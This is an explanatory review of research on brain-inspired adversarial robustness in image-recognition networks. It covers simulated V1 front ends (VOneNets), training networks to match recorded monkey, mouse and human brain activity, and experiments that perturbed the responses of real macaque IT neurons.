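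Without noise, accuracy under attack was 20.5%, about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet50's, so the filters and the two cell types provide little adversarial robustness by themselves.

Noise alone doesn't produce the full gain either. Adding the same kind of noise, scaled to the same spike counts, after the first stage of an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of VOneResNet50's gain on attacks and corruptions combined. Noise and V1-like filters together therefore help much more than the sum of their separate effects.

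The uniform variant draws each filter setting evenly from the range found in V1, so it has V1-like filters in the wrong proportions. Its accuracy under attack did not differ measurably from that of the full version, so the proportions measured in V1 seem to contribute nothing to adversarial robustness. Dapello and colleagues conclude that all components of the block work together to improve robustness, which is fair for most of the components.

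Some changes to the simulated V1 involved a trade-off between kinds of image damage. For instance, removing the finest filters improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images by several points but reduced it on foggy ones. This suggests combining several simulated V1s. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes an extension of VOneNets that does this, with each simulated V1 targeting a particular type of attack or corruption.

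### The same V1 score at two levels of robustness

The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in V1 responses, after correction for the neurons' noise. This was more than any ordinary network in the team's survey explained, and about as much as the adversarially trained ones did. The score depends on the filter settings, as the same kind of filter bank explained only 29.6% with settings from an earlier model of V1.

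Dapello and colleagues report very similar V1 explained variance with and without the simulated noise, although accuracy under attack is 51.1% with it and 20.5% without it. The explained variance hardly changes because neural predictivity concerns a neuron's average response to each image. The noise changes how much a unit's activity varies around its average but not the average itself, so it gives the regression no new information.

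The two networks have the same filters and nonlinearities, so they would be about equally robust if neural predictivity determined robustness. But their V1 score describes only the front end, while the result of an attack depends on every layer up to the output. The layers after the front end learn different weights when the front end is noisy during training than when it isn't.

Resemblance to V1 may still matter. Real V1 neurons are noisy, so adding noise makes the network more like V1 in a way that neural predictivity doesn't measure. Researchers correct for the neurons' variability when they calculate that score, yet variability is the property that matters most for robustness in this design. Dapello and colleagues write that much theoretical work remains on when and why matching biology makes networks more robust.

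### Why training with noise helps even after the noise is off

Noise could protect a network simply by confusing the attacker, who calculates the best change for one set of random responses before the network produces another. To measure this effect, the team trained VOneResNet50 with noise and switched the noise off for both the attack and the final answer. More than half of the gain in white-box accuracy remained, so the noise must also have changed what the later layers learned.

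A standard approximation shows how. Let $L(R)$ be the loss when the units of the VOneBlock have responses $R_1, R_2$ and so on. During training, the loss averaged over the noise is roughly

$$\mathbb E\,[L(\tilde R)]\approx L(R)+\frac12\sum_i R_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial R_i^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large if the loss curves sharply when a unit's response changes, and it gives more weight to strongly active units because their noise is larger. Training reduces the sum of both terms, so it favours weights that give the correct answer across a range of V1 responses around the average. The network keeps those weights when the noise is off. An adversarial change can affect the answer only by changing the VOneBlock's responses, and it now has to change them more. The approximation assumes small noise, so it is only a rough guide for noise this large.

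Noise in the training images doesn't have the same effect, and the reason is less obvious. The network with noise and style training reached only 17.3% under attack, barely more than the ordinary ResNet50. One plausible reason is that random changes to pixels mostly cancel out when a filter adds them up, so large disturbances rarely reach the later layers. Noise added after the filters doesn't go through that first round of averaging.

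### Doubts about the attacks

Four reviewers assessed the paper by Dapello and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published their reports. The most sceptical noted that dozens of earlier defences, including some based on noise, had failed once somebody attacked them properly. The team had used only one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps. This reviewer worried that the steps were too small and that the attack could get stuck before finding the most damaging change.

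The noise also makes the gradient vary from one calculation to the next, so the attack averaged ten gradients at every step. Ten might be too few, because responses averaged about 0.3 spikes and the noise was larger than that. Another reviewer questioned the quality of these gradient estimates.

The final version of the paper includes further checks. At a budget of 1/255, averaging 128 gradients and using a better step size reduced VOneResNet50's accuracy from about 29% to 26%, while the ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8%. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy by another half point, and restarting it from several random points made no difference. The team also tried an attack that searches along the boundary between the correct answer and a wrong one, with the network's noise switched off so that random gradients could not hide a weakness. The results were nearly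 the same as with PGD at budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255.

These controls are good evidence that the robustness is real at budgets this small. The sceptical reviewer supported publication but remained somewhat doubtful, mainly because the paper did not clearly explain the effect. A third reviewer had asked whether the effect was specific to V1, since added noise and large filters might produce it in any front end.

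### Budgets in grey levels

Pixel values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255 in steps called grey levels, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255 lets an attack change each value by up to one level. Budgets of 1/1020, 4/255 and 8/255 allow changes of a quarter of a level, four levels and eight levels. The attacks in the 2020 comparison went no further than one level or its rough equivalent under the other measures, but the adversarially trained network had been trained to withstand changes of four levels.

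Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained their own slightly modified VOneResNet50 and tested it over a wider range:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Grey levels | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.25 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 16/255 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

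The simulated V1 makes a large difference against attacks that change the image by up to one grey level, but almost none at four. Averaged over twelve attacks, including the stronger ones, VOneResNet50 scored 26.1% and the adversarially trained network 31.3%. The near tie in 2020 therefore depended on the attacks being weak. People still find a change of four grey levels hard to notice, so a network that fails at that level does not have humanlike robustness.

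Like the choice of attacks, the choice of a 25-millisecond window for counting spikes slightly favoured VOneResNet50. The team says it did not optimize the network for robustness, and most of the block's settings do come from biology. But it chose this window partly because shorter windows, which have fewer spikes and therefore relatively more noise, tended to give higher accuracy under attack. The differences between windows were small, though, and the team could have gained more by using fewer channels, since versions with 64 or 128 were the most robust.

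### Wavelets with plain noise

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock at eight grey levels, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They also built a rival front end that uses no measurements from neurons. It consists of a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical procedure that slides oriented wave patterns of several sizes across the image, takes the magnitude of each response and averages it over a small neighbourhood:

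$$\phi*\big|\psi_\lambda * x\big|$$

Here $\psi_\lambda$ is a wave pattern with a particular size and orientation, and $\phi$ is the averaging filter. The transform also applies the wave patterns to the magnitudes from the first round. Su and Kempe then add Gaussian noise with the same variance for every unit, whatever its response.

Accuracy under PGD was about 9% for the simulated V1, 31% for adversarial training and up to 25% for wavelets:

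| Front end or training | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The figures for noise are standard deviations. With the weaker noise, the wavelet network was nearly as accurate on unaltered images as the VOneBlock network and more than twice as accurate under PGD. Noise was essential to both front ends, as it was in the 2020 experiments.

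The AutoAttack column doesn't make sense as a measure of robustness. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is supposed to be at least as damaging as PGD. When it replaces PGD, accuracy falls from 31.5% to 26.2% for the adversarially trained network, which has no noise. But accuracy rises for the noisy networks, from 9.5% to 27.6% with the VOneBlock and by 15 points or more with wavelets. Since PGD can reduce the VOneBlock network's accuracy to 9.5%, AutoAttack must have missed many damaging changes.

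A possible explanation is that AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the network mislabels it. A noisy network may mislabel an image only by chance and get it right on the next try. If the AutoAttack figures were accurate, the VOneBlock would be slightly better than adversarial training, contrary to the paper's conclusion. These figures also make the wavelet result less certain, because an attack better suited to noise might reduce the 25% as well.

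All these networks have only three convolutional layers, and the front end replaces one of them. With noise or adversarial training, they classify fewer than 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is poor for this dataset. Su and Kempe also used the default settings of the VOneBlock, which was designed for images seven times as wide. A deeper network or better-adapted filters might change the comparison.

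Su and Kempe describe their front end as a physics-based alternative to careful imitation of the monkey brain, but a filter bank of oriented waves followed by a magnitude is very close to the formula for complex cells. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against needing V1's measured settings and particular kind of noise than against V1-like processing in general. When they instead combined neuronal noise with fixed random filters, accuracy under PGD was only 0.07%, so the type of filter seems to matter.

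They also tried plain noise with the VOneBlock. Accuracy under PGD fell almost to zero, and they concluded that noise in this block apparently has to depend on the response. The test doesn't establish this, because the amount of noise changed too. Under their formula, the neuronal noise has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{0.07}/0.35$, or about 0.76, even in a silent unit. The strongest plain noise they tried in the block had a standard deviation of 0.35.

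### Whether the filters have to match V1's proportions

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) seems to contradict the finding that uniform filter settings do no harm. The team put two versions of the VOneBlock, both without noise, in front of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They sampled one version's filter settings from the measured distributions and the other's uniformly and independently from the same range. They trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and images 64 pixels wide.

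On corrupted images, accuracy averaged about 24% with V1's proportions and 22% with uniform ones. The ordinary ResNet18 also averaged about 22%, so the uniform filters brought no overall benefit. The 2-point difference is small, but the version with V1's proportions was ahead on all 15 kinds of corruption.

Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to particular groups of filters. They measured each group's influence by multiplying its number of channels by their average activity and by the average size of the next layer's weights for them. Where both versions had similar filters, the next layer had learned similar weights for them. But in the uniform version, the largest influence came from filters with very fine stripes and very small receptive fields. These filters respond strongly and are almost absent from V1 and from the version that copies it.

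Both versions have similar numbers of filters with fine stripes, so, according to the paper, V1's proportions don't help simply by excluding fine detail, where much of the damage in noisy images lies. The versions differ in how they combine stripe width and receptive field size.

The word "necessary" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports. The experiment compares V1's proportions with only one alternative. A set of filters that left out the tiny, strongly responding ones but otherwise looked nothing like V1 might do just as well. The experiment also included no adversarial attacks, so its result doesn't conflict with the 2020 ablation, in which uniform settings lowered VOneResNet50's score by about a point on corruptions and not at all under attack. V1's proportions seem to help somewhat against ordinary image damage, but there is no evidence so far that they help against adversarial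 changes.

### Adding the retina and thalamus

The VOneBlock receives pixels directly, whereas V1 receives signals that the retina and the thalamus have already processed. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) simulated these earlier stages, again without noise and on Tiny ImageNet. In front of ResNet18, these simulated stages improved accuracy on corrupted images by 12.7% relative to the ordinary network. The simulated V1 improved it by 10.3%, and the two together by 18.1%. In front of VGG16, the simulated V1 alone improved accuracy by only 2.8%, so the benefit depends on the layers behind it.

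The 2025 version by Piper and colleagues adds noise, uses full-size ImageNet pictures and includes adversarial attacks. Its first stage adjusts for overall brightness. The next compares each small spot with its surroundings, using the difference between a narrow and a wide bell-shaped filter:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\right)-k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k$ is the relative strength of the surround. The block then divides each response by a measure of nearby contrast, so activity rises less than proportionally as contrast increases. Three channels imitate P cells, which compare colours, and one imitates M cells, which respond to brightness. The team adjusted the settings until six properties, such as the size of the centre, matched averages measured in the thalamus. ResNet50 with this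 block in front of the VOneBlock is called EVResNet50.

EVResNet50 was more robust than VOneResNet50 at a budget of one grey level, with an accuracy of 38.8% compared with 30.4%. Its accuracy fell to 3.0% at four grey levels and to zero at sixteen. It also lost 2.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Its shape bias, the tendency to choose shape over texture when the two conflict, was 48.9%, compared with 31.6% for VOneResNet50 and 18.8% for ResNet50.

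Piper and colleagues also combined these networks with PRIME, a training method that exposes a network to many kinds of distorted images. PRIME raised ResNet50's accuracy on corrupted images from about 39% to 52.6%, and adding the front end (the simulated retina, thalamus and V1) raised it only to 53.2%. But under the twelve adversarial attacks, the front end raised accuracy from 14.3% to 30.7%. So when training already covers common corruptions, the front end helps mainly against adversarial attacks.

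The team also measured how closely each front end matches V1, using the usual explained variance and a comparison of the distributions of 22 response properties, such as receptive field size and how much a neuron's response drops when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field. The second measure involves no fitting. The white-box scores here come from six weaker attacks, up to one grey level.

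| Network | V1 explained variance | V1 response properties | White-box attacks | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.271 | 0.637 | 16.4% | 75.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 0.375 | 0.754 | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| EVResNet50 | 0.364 | 0.826 | 53.8% | 70.5% |
| EVResNet50 without contrast adjustment | 0.374 | 0.768 | 53.5% | 70.7% |
| EVResNet50 without M cells | 0.368 | 0.763 | 54.0% | 70.3% |
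| EVResNet50 without P cells | 0.350 | 0.845 | 46.7% | 60.7% |

Among the networks with a simulated V1, neither measure of resemblance to V1 closely tracks robustness. EVResNet50 predicts V1 neurons slightly less well than VOneResNet50 but is more robust. Removing either the contrast adjustment or the M cells from EVResNet50 makes its response properties match V1 much less well but barely changes its accuracy under attack. Removing the P cells gives the best match to V1's response properties and the lowest accuracy under attack, mainly because the network has lost colour and is worse at recognition in general. It still keeps about 77% of its normal accuracy under attack, almost the same proportion as the full EVResNet50.

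Against the small perturbations tested, a noisy front end can provide most of the protection without simulating V1. When Piper and colleagues removed the VOneBlock but kept the simulated retina and thalamus, accuracy under attack was 51.8%, slightly higher than VOneResNet50 achieves with the VOneBlock alone. Removing the noise from the retina and thalamus instead lowered accuracy more, to 48.5%. These results answer part of the third reviewer's question from 2020.

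*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) also protects networks with a filter modelled on the retina instead of a simulated V1. The fixed filter imitates gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells, and processes the image before an otherwise ordinary network receives it. The paper reports that this significantly improves the robustness of several popular networks to various attacks.

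## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

The VOneBlock copies only the properties of V1 that physiologists had measured and that its designers chose to include. Another approach is to record the brain's responses to pictures and train a network to reproduce them while it learns to label photographs. Whatever makes the brain's responses useful might then carry over to the network, even if nobody has identified it. Networks trained this way tend to be more robust, but the gains against adversarial attacks are small. In one experiment, training on shuffled brain data produced about half the gain that real data did.

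### Two losses at once

The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{neural}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong labels. The second measures how much the activity in some layer of the network differs from recorded brain activity, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Training is ordinary when $\alpha$ is zero, but if $\alpha$ is very large, the network learns to match the neurons and the labels have little effect. The two terms can use different pictures, so the animals don't have to see the whole training set.

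Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, matched similarity structure instead of individual neurons. They took the patterns of activity that two pictures $i$ and $j$ evoke, subtracted the average pattern from each, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them, $S_{ij}$. They did this for both the neurons and the network, and penalized the difference:

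$$\mathcal L_{\text{neural}}=\big[\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{network}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big]^2$$

The arctanh function stretches differences between values close to 1 or −1. Suppose a cup and a bowl have a similarity of 0.6 in the brain and 0.2 in the network. The penalty for this pair is 0.24, and with $\alpha=20$, the value in the main experiment, it adds 4.8 to the loss. A network that guesses at random among ten categories has a label loss of 2.3, so the neural term has a lot of influence.

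The alternative is to add a readout that predicts each neuron's response, and to penalize its errors. Li and colleagues consider this a looser constraint because the readout can compensate for many differences between the network and the brain. The three-unit network in the earlier cup example would incur no penalty.

### Mouse V1 and small grey pictures

Li and colleagues used mice because genetic tools make it possible to record about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. The mice could run on a treadmill while they viewed 5,100 grey-scale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. Most photographs appeared only once, which made the responses very noisy, so the team trained a small network to predict them from the picture, the animal's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil. For 100 repeated photographs, similarities between the predicted responses to different photographs correlated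 at 0.73 with similarities based on responses averaged over repeats. Similarities from single showings correlated at only 0.39. The team averaged the predictions over eight recording sessions and used the result as the training target.

A ResNet18 then learned to sort grey-scale CIFAR-10 pictures while matching these similarities. On pictures with the strongest random noise, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet18. To measure adversarial robustness, the team looked for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel each of 1,000 test pictures. These are the medians:

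| What the second term matched | $\ell_\infty$, in grey levels | $\ell_2$, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Another network's features | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The other network was a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, and the team used the layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1. Copying good visual features is therefore not enough for the full gain. Shuffling assigns the similarities to the wrong pairs of photographs, so they no longer carry information about the pictures, yet the shuffled target still produced about half of the gain under both measures. That half must come from something generic, perhaps just having a second objective during training, and only the other half depends on how mouse V1 responds to particular pictures.

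### Monkey V1 as a second task

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used the readout method. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques, which viewed a total of 24,075 grey-scale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each. A network trained on these recordings then supplied predicted responses to all 100,000 training pictures in a grey-scale Tiny ImageNet. A VGG19 learned to label the pictures and, from one of its early layers, to reproduce the predicted responses. Training also set the balance between the two tasks:

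$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\mathcal L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n$$

A larger $\sigma_n$ gives the neural term less weight, and the logarithms stop both $\sigma$ values from growing without limit. For given losses, the total is lowest when $\sigma_c^2=2\mathcal L_{\text{label}}$ and $\sigma_n^2=\mathcal L_{\text{neural}}$. A 1% reduction in either loss then lowers the total by the same amount, regardless of their scales.

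The resulting network was more accurate than an ordinary VGG19 on 9 of 14 kinds of image damage, mainly noise, blur and digital damage such as compression. It was no better on weather effects, including fog, which VOneResNet50 also handles poorly. Training on shuffled responses brought no benefit, so in this case the gain seems to depend on pairing the pictures with the right responses.

Safarani and colleagues also tested whether a network can become more robust by learning to match responses to undamaged pictures. They replaced the monkeys' responses with the activity of a network trained on damaged pictures. A second network, which saw only undamaged pictures but learned to match that activity, became almost as robust as the first on most kinds of damage. Matching responses can therefore make a network more robust, even when the responses don't come from a brain.

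This experiment did not include adversarial attacks. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, later attacked networks trained with monkey or mouse data. The monkey data raised the average change needed to fool VGG19 from 1.93 to 2.64 grey levels, and the mouse data raised it from 1.34 to 3.09 for ResNet18. These values are higher than those from 2019 at least partly because the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer.

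### Macaque IT

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) extended the method to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the end of the ventral stream. They recorded from IT in six macaques and used the data to adjust all the layers of networks that could already recognize objects, while preserving their accuracy. By varying the training conditions, they produced networks that resembled IT to different degrees. They checked this resemblance against recordings from animals not used in the training.

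Networks more similar to inferior temporal (IT) cortex matched people's errors on individual images more closely and were more robust to adversarial attacks. Testing on new animals rules out the possibility that the networks had only learned the quirks of certain neurons. The gains carried over to pictures with different image statistics, but not to object categories absent from the IT training data. Training therefore seems to have taught the networks something about how IT responds to the categories in that data, rather than making them generally resistant to attack.

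The behavioural result is valuable because the network's errors became more like people's even though the neural data came only from monkeys. A network can resist attacks in many ways unrelated to primate vision, but it is less obvious why an arbitrary constraint would make its errors more humanlike.

### Comparison with adversarial training

By the measure in the table above, Li and colleagues report a median of 7.4 grey levels for the best adversarially trained network and 0.87 for the network trained on mouse data. Adversarial training's improvement over ordinary training was almost 30 times as large as the improvement from training on mouse data. A change of 0.87 grey levels is within the narrow range where VOneNets do well.

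Adversarial training has an advantage in this comparison because it trains a network on the kind of change used in the test. Matching mouse V1 improved robustness under both measures without any attack during training, and only about doubled the training time. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which might show whether neural data add anything to a network that is already robust.

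### What shuffled data can rule out

An extra loss term can help a network simply by reducing overfitting to its training images, so researchers shuffle the neural data as a control. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) notes that this control has sometimes left no evidence that the neural data itself helps. Federer and colleagues (2020) found that training a network on macaque V1 recordings made it more accurate and more robust to wrong labels in its training set, but random data with similar statistics worked about as well.

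Jain and colleagues trained CORnet-Z, a shallow network, on the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 while matching it to macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT at once. They tried three loss functions for the matching and tested the resulting networks on 19 kinds of image damage. VICReg, which makes the network's and the brain's representations of the same picture more similar while keeping those of different pictures varied, brought significant gains over ordinary training on images altered by contrast changes, saturation changes, fog or frost. DCCA, which maximizes the correlation between transformed network and brain activity, brought no significant gains.

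Under DCCA, the real recordings did not make the network significantly better than ordinary training, but shuffling them made it perform much worse on all 19 kinds of damage. The shuffled recordings had therefore probably harmed the network. To show that neural data help, a network trained on real recordings has to outperform both one trained on shuffled recordings and one given ordinary training. VICReg met both conditions for contrast, fog and frost. With the third loss function, InfoNCE, shuffling made no difference.

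These results are modest, and the network classified only about 45% of undamaged pictures correctly. A deeper network or more recordings might improve them. The IT data covered only 3,200 images. The matching also went through small trainable networks, which could have corrected much of the mismatch themselves and left CORnet-Z little changed.

Shuffling also can't show how much of the gain in robustness in the mouse and monkey V1 experiments came from the neurons and how much from the network used to predict their responses. The training targets were that network's predictions, not the recordings it was fitted to. When Li and colleagues used the raw mouse data, they did not see the same gain. They attribute this to noise in the recordings, which is plausible. But the predictor was heavily constrained and probably responded smoothly to changes in a picture, and it may have passed on some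 of that smoothness. Shuffling destroys the predictor's contribution along with the neurons'. A better control would use a predictor of the same design fitted to something other than neural responses.

### Whether the gain comes from ignoring fine detail

A network could also become more robust just by relying less on fine detail, where small adversarial changes have much of their effect. Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with hybrid pictures that combine the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine structure of another. The network trained on mouse data chose the label of the coarse photograph more readily than an ordinary network did. The team also found that blurring every picture before it enters the network protects against adversarial attacks and common kinds of image corruption, without any neural data.

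Coarse vision explains the monkey results less well than the mouse results. For the ordinary VGG19, half of the power in adversarial image changes lay below a spatial frequency of 0.316 (as a fraction of the sampling frequency). The figure was nearly the same for the version trained on monkey data, at 0.306. In the mouse experiment, it fell from 0.442 to 0.316.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the explanation experimentally. They started with networks that were each trained on ImageNet while matching fMRI responses from one of seven areas of the human ventral stream. Robustness rose steadily from networks matched to V1 to those matched to a late area called TO, and all were more robust than controls trained with random signals or shuffled responses. This is consistent with later areas providing a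 better training signal. But the networks were always matched at the layer just before the output, which may suit late areas better than V1.

Shao and colleagues used the adversarial changes that fooled each network to infer which spatial frequencies it relied on. Across the matched and control networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which matters greatly for human object recognition. Robustness also correlated at 0.87 with reliance on very coarse structure, below 3.5 cycles per image.

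The team then trained new networks without brain data and pushed them towards these bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Greater reliance on the middle band made networks less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Greater reliance on coarse structure made them slightly more robust, although it shifted their frequency use much further than the brain data had. Networks pushed towards both bands at once were also less robust than ordinarily trained ones.

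These results are compatible with the success of blurring. A blurring filter that stays in place during an attack removes part of the adversarial change, whereas Shao and colleagues altered only some training pictures and tested the networks on unfiltered input. But their results make it unlikely that a preference for certain frequencies explains most of the benefit of matching human brain activity.

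The arrangement of categories in the network's activity may matter more. In earlier work with these networks, the activity patterns for each category were more compact and easier to separate with a weighted sum, much as they are in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Giving a network only the coarse arrangement found in the human brain was enough to roughly reproduce the benefit.

### A causal claim about training

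The networks in a survey differ in many ways at once, but in a joint-training experiment researchers choose the added loss term and keep everything else the same. Jain and colleagues even gave each matched network the same starting weights and picture order as its ordinary counterpart. If the matched networks are reliably more robust, the added term must be the cause. A survey also leaves open whether a closer match to the brain makes networks more robust or robustness improves the match, since Kong and colleagues found that robust networks predict V1 better.

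These experiments test the effect of a training signal. Controls that shuffle the brain responses among pictures can show that the signal works because each response is paired with the right picture, but they can't show that the trained network processes pictures as the brain does. The loss constrains only one or a few layers, on a limited set of pictures, and training can satisfy it in any way the network's design allows.

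Safarani and colleagues found signs of such differences when they reconstructed pictures from the activity of a single layer. They limited the total contrast of each reconstruction, so it could contain only what affected the layer most. Reconstructions from the network trained on monkey data emphasized edges and the most eye-catching parts of a scene. Those from the network trained on damaged pictures, and from the one trained to match its activity, preserved more of the whole picture. All three networks were more robust than an ordinary network, but probably for different reasons.

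## Perturbing the responses of real IT neurons

Training a network to match IT is a promising defence if IT's own responses withstand small adversarial changes. Testing this with a white-box attack would require the neurons' gradients, which nobody can calculate for a living brain. Researchers instead fit a network to the recorded sites, use its gradients to design images, and show these images to the monkey. They can then refit the network to the new responses and repeat the process. Small changes to an image can greatly change the responses of IT sites. Researchers also use this method to compare networks, because a network fitted to the wrong features yields images that have little effect on the neurons.

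### Synthesized images for V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, ran this loop once in V4, the area before IT. They fitted a network to the responses of 5 to 40 V4 sites at a time, then generated images predicted to maximise a chosen site's response. The images don't resemble natural objects, yet the targeted sites responded about 40% more strongly to them than to natural images, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. In a harder version of the task, they tried to raise one site's response while keeping its neighbours' responses low. This worked for most of the sites tested, even though some had overlapping receptive fields.

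The network's accuracy at predicting exact responses was about 54% for the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. Raising a neuron's response is an easier test, since the network only has to predict which changes increase it, not by how much.

Bashivan and colleagues did not refit their network to the neural responses it had evoked. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* describes a later V4 model that was refit to such responses by alternating between recording and training.

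### Six days of attacks on 21 sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, moved to IT and allowed only small changes to photographs, whereas the V4 images could look like anything. They began with the best network from their search for a model of IT, a ResNet50 adversarially trained with a budget of 2. They gave it 21 outputs, one for each recording site in one macaque, with random initial weights.

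For each site and photograph, the team computed the changes that would most raise and most lower the predicted response, and kept whichever had the larger effect. The monkey kept its eyes on the screen while original and altered photographs appeared in random order for 100 milliseconds each. On average, 25 minutes separated a photograph from its altered version, so the neurons are unlikely to have adapted to the picture. After each session, the team retrained the whole network on the responses to both kinds of image and prepared attacks on new photographs for the next day. At the smallest budget, the changes in response were 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

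To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues define a normalized sensitivity:

$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\qquad \tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathbb E_x\,[\,s_i(x,\varepsilon)\,]}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to photograph $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered photographs. If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and attacks shift them by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ allows neurons to be compared with network units, whose responses are in arbitrary units rather than spikes per second.

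The budget limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to an image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white uses $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a budget of 1 changes each colour value by about 0.66 on a 0–255 scale, and a budget of 10 by about 6.6. When people had to say whether two successive images were identical, they were right 51% of the time for changes of size 1, against 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to attack a monkey's neurons and behaviour used changes of 21 to 43, which are plainly visible.

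### More sensitive than a robust network

In an ordinary ResNet50, attacks changed the responses of units in the last layer before the output by more than ten times $\sigma_i$ on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But the units of two networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

All 21 sites responded more strongly to attacks as the budget rose from 1 to 10, so a few unusual neurons don't explain the effect. The team also tested three sites on 100 photographs each, with more repeats, and found the same rise for most photographs. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, as did a small step towards a picture from another category. Physiologists had mostly studied untargeted changes like these, or much larger ones, which would explain why they thought IT neurons didn't respond to such small differences.

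Guo and colleagues also tested whether attacks could override a site's preference for certain categories. One site responded most to pressure gauges and very little to dogs. With a change of size 2.5, it responded to photographs of dogs as strongly as it normally did to gauges. The paper is inconsistent about how typical this is. Its text puts the average change needed at slightly over 2.5, while a caption gives an average of 4.0 and 2.5 for this site alone. With changes of up to size 10, altered photographs from non-preferred categories drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from their preferred categories. The altered photographs usually didn't look like anything from the preferred categories, so a high firing rate doesn't guarantee that a picture contains what the site normally prefers.

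### Why the neural figure is a lower bound

The formula defines sensitivity by the most damaging change within the budget, but the team could test the neurons only with changes derived from an imperfect model of the sites. For the network units, they had exact gradients and took the best of 100 attacks from different random starting points. The figures for the networks are therefore probably close to final, but a better model of the sites could show that the neurons are more sensitive than measured.

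Noise could have pushed the neural figure in the other direction. Two averages of a noisy response differ even when the image change has no effect, and taking the absolute value would count every such difference as sensitivity. Guo and colleagues avoided this by using the direction that the model had predicted for each change. If $\Delta_j$ is the measured change for photograph $j$ and $\hat\Delta_j$ the predicted one, then, leaving noise aside,

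$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{sign}(\hat\Delta_j)\,\Delta_j\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\Delta_j|$$

Suppose the model predicts an increase for three photographs, and the real changes are 12, 9 and −3 spikes per second. The estimate is the mean of these changes, 6, although their average size ignoring sign is 8. Random differences tend to cancel out in the mean, so wrong predictions can only make the neurons look less sensitive than they are.

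This strengthens the comparison with robust networks but weakens the one with the ordinary ResNet50. Better attacks could only widen IT's small gap with the robust networks, but they would narrow its tenfold gap with ResNet50.

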